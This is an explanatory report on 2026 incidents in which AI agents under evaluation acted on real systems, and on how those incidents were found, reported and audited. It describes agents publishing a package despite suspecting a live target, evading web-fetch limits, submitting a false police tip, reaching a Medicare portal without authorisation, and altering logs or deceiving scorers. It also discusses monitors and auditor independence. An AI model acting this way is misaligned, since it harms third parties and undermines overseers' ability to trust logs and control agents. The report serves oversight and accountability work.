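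In replays of the moment when the model was about to commit to publishing the package, it acknowledged that the target might be real about 11% of the time, rising to 88% when there were stronger signs of a real system. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those stronger signs. It stopped using its original route only when told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the model.

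In the replays of several steps, another model invented the tool results. Each replay also began partway through the original run, so the model may partly have been continuing what it had already started. The replays are good evidence that the model's stated belief doesn't fully explain its actions, but they don't show how often it would do the same in a fresh run.

### Less serious cases found in the autumn

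In September, Anthropic had ruled out only other incidents of similar or greater severity. On October 9, it described lesser ones in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), in four groups:

- running commands on an outside server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- reaching data that required a fee or an access token
- evading limits on the tool that fetches web pages

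Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each one and briefed the White House. Anthropic named none of the organisations, partly at their request, and gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the cases against the affected organisations' records.

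Simulated and real effects were easy to confuse here too. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that an unreleased model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

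Philadelphia police published their own account of one case. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and reached a page about an unsolved murder. It sent a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, ten weeks later. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* adds that the company told the police in the week of October 9. The agent's instructions barred it from creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but didn't mention forms. A search for intrusions would probably have missed the tip, because the agent had used a public form in the normal way, so a reviewer had to notice that the text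 was false.

### From event to discovery to notice

The Australian case is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. This happened early on June 19 in Australia (June 18 in the United States).

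OpenAI's security team had documented the access by August 12, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. It emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on September 10. The table compares this with the other cases.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August, about seven months later | By September 9 |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | July 24, up to four months later | From July 27 |
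| OpenAI and the Australian portal | June 19 | By August 12, up to 54 days later | September 10, at least 29 days after discovery |
| Anthropic and the false police tip | July 18 | September 28, 72 days later | Week of October 9 |
| Tests at the UK's AI Security Institute | July 25–28 | July 28, up to three days later | Public report on August 4 |

In the Anthropic cases, most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the event. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the Australian case, then at least four more weeks to report it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was disappointed by the delay in notification and asked why the government's own systems had failed to detect the access.

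Further delays followed the notice. OpenAI had written to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and Information Age found that nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email. A company that discovers such a case could shorten this delay by also contacting the country's cybersecurity agency and by keeping a list of emergency contacts.

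OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Because OpenAI had done that review itself, the Australian government began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that in September, the deputy prime minister described the agent's contact with three other websites as entirely normal. According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those organisations, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Both the website's log and the agent's transcript can be useful in such cases, because a failed request can look like an ordinary visit in the log, while the transcript may show its purpose.

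Legal deadlines have a limited effect on these delays. On October 9, US officials said AI companies must notify affected parties of incidents involving their models. But as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out, reporting duties begin only once a company knows about an incident. Unless the law also requires companies to search for incidents, a company that rarely reviews its transcripts will have less to report.

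### Why the British case was faster

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. Unlike Anthropic, it had given them internet access on purpose. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, none of which succeeded.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on July 28. According to Cyber Daily, AISI began investigating within an hour of noticing them. Out-Law reports that AISI ended the tests and quarantined the systems involved.

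The hour therefore measures AISI's response after discovery. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which dates the activity to July 25–28, so some of it may have gone unnoticed for three days. That was still much faster than the other cases, probably for three reasons:

- The alert came from outgoing traffic during the tests, so nobody had to suspect a problem before searching for it.
- AISI knew that the internet connection was real.
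- It had only 122 runs to examine, so it could move quickly from the alert to the agents' actions.

Traffic monitoring wouldn't have helped in every case. The false police tip was a few lines of text sent to an ordinary website, so its volume would hardly have stood out. To catch such actions, a monitor has to compare the content of each request with the agent's task.

Anthropic has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to verify the network configuration before each evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions, such as telling the agent not to use the internet, because a statement that it has no internet access may be false. According to Search Engine Journal, after the October cases the company cut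 off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### The outside investigation at OpenAI

In all of these reviews except AISI's, a company searched its own records and decided what to publish about its own product. An outside investigator can check the company's report, but only with the access the company grants.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research shows how such an arrangement works. Wijk and colleagues describe these terms:

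| Term | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days in total at OpenAI's offices, for three investigators |
| Period in scope | June 26 to July 13, with most of the work on July 7–13 |
| Questions | Seven, about the agents' behaviour |
| Out of scope | Earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies |
| Payment | None |
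| Publication | The investigators could describe the scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

In a statement attached to their report, the investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text. Readers can't see the removed material, but they have the investigators' judgement of whether it mattered. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

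The investigators warn that the reconstructed times in their report's charts may contain small errors. They also used a model to sort the agents' messages into categories. The model couldn't reliably separate attempts to deceive the scorer from attempts to alter logs, so the investigators combined the two categories.

Most of the warnings that OpenAI missed before July 8 fell outside the period the investigators covered, so the previous section's account of those warnings depends on OpenAI. The investigators didn't examine how OpenAI handled its own investigation. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. Their work is much stronger evidence of what the agents did in the second week of July than of whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier.

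### A longer investigation at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents over eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

Preparing for an outside investigation can itself be useful, since it led Anthropic's staff to transcripts that their first search had missed. But the arrangement is voluntary, and an investigator who depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. Extra time also helps less if the agreed scope excludes the system where the problem occurred.

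### Grading an auditor's independence

People usually describe an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a protocol that grades independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor (P), which components the auditor shares with the audited system (S), and who could have altered the evidence (E). The grades for P and E are as follows:

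| Grade | Who controls the auditor (P) | What the evidence can withstand (E) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited team reviews itself | Nothing: it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Changes by the agent, as with logs the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Changes after recording, as with logs anchored outside the company |
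| 3 | An organisation that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | False entries at the time of recording, through hardware that proves which program produced them |

The S grade applies when the auditor uses AI. The auditor's *substrate* is everything its behaviour depends on, including the model family, training data, tools, safety filters and hosting. An untrusted copy of the agent's own model gets 0, and a trusted but weaker model gets at least 2. A person who redoes an important check by hand counts as 3 for that check.

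The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

grade = min(P, S, E)

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the minimum because strength in one respect can't make up for weakness in another. An outside auditor with a different model will still reach the wrong conclusion from a convincing false log.

Their argument about shared components rests on a short calculation. Suppose that the agent and the auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and that the correlation between their misses is ρ. The probability that both miss it is

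p² + ρp(1 − p)

If a reviewer and an outside auditor each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. That share rises to 12% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% if the correlation is 1, in which case the auditor finds nothing the reviewer missed.

More auditors of the same kind help very little. If every pair has correlation ρ, then n auditors are worth

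n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated the performance of a typical internal audit that had a human audit team, a second agent from the same model family and logs controlled by the provider. It would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, and none in half of the fault categories. The 5.9% is calculated, not measured from real audits, and assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses shared a cause with the first agent's and that the internal team would report a fault with probability 0.6. The zero result for half of the categories doesn't depend on either assumption.

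By these criteria, the METR and Redwood Research investigation scores well on control, because the investigators came from outside and took no payment, though they had no enforceable right of access. But they relied on transcripts that OpenAI controlled, some of which agents had altered, so E is at most 1, and so is the score for the whole investigation. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts scores low on both control and shared components, because Anthropic reviewed itself and used Claude to judge Claude.

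Publishing all three grades, as the protocol requires, is better than publishing a single number, which leaves out useful differences. An experienced outside team and a company's own staff would both get 1 if they used the same logs, although most readers would trust the outside team more. With all three published, the low overall grade shows which improvement would be most useful. For the investigation at OpenAI, that would have been a log that neither the agents nor OpenAI could alter.

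Even a grade of 3 does not measure whether the auditor looked in the right place. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a provider of verification tools that recorded the contents of public web addresses. For 74 of these addresses, the recording stopped at exactly the largest size the software could read. A signature on such a recording would be valid but cover only the beginning of the page.

The protocol therefore requires each important record to show whether the observation was complete, which population it came from, and what the auditor left out and why. Anthropic's July review covered runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. An outside auditor who asked how Anthropic chose those runs would have had a reason to look for missing ones, including the batch that contained the January incident.
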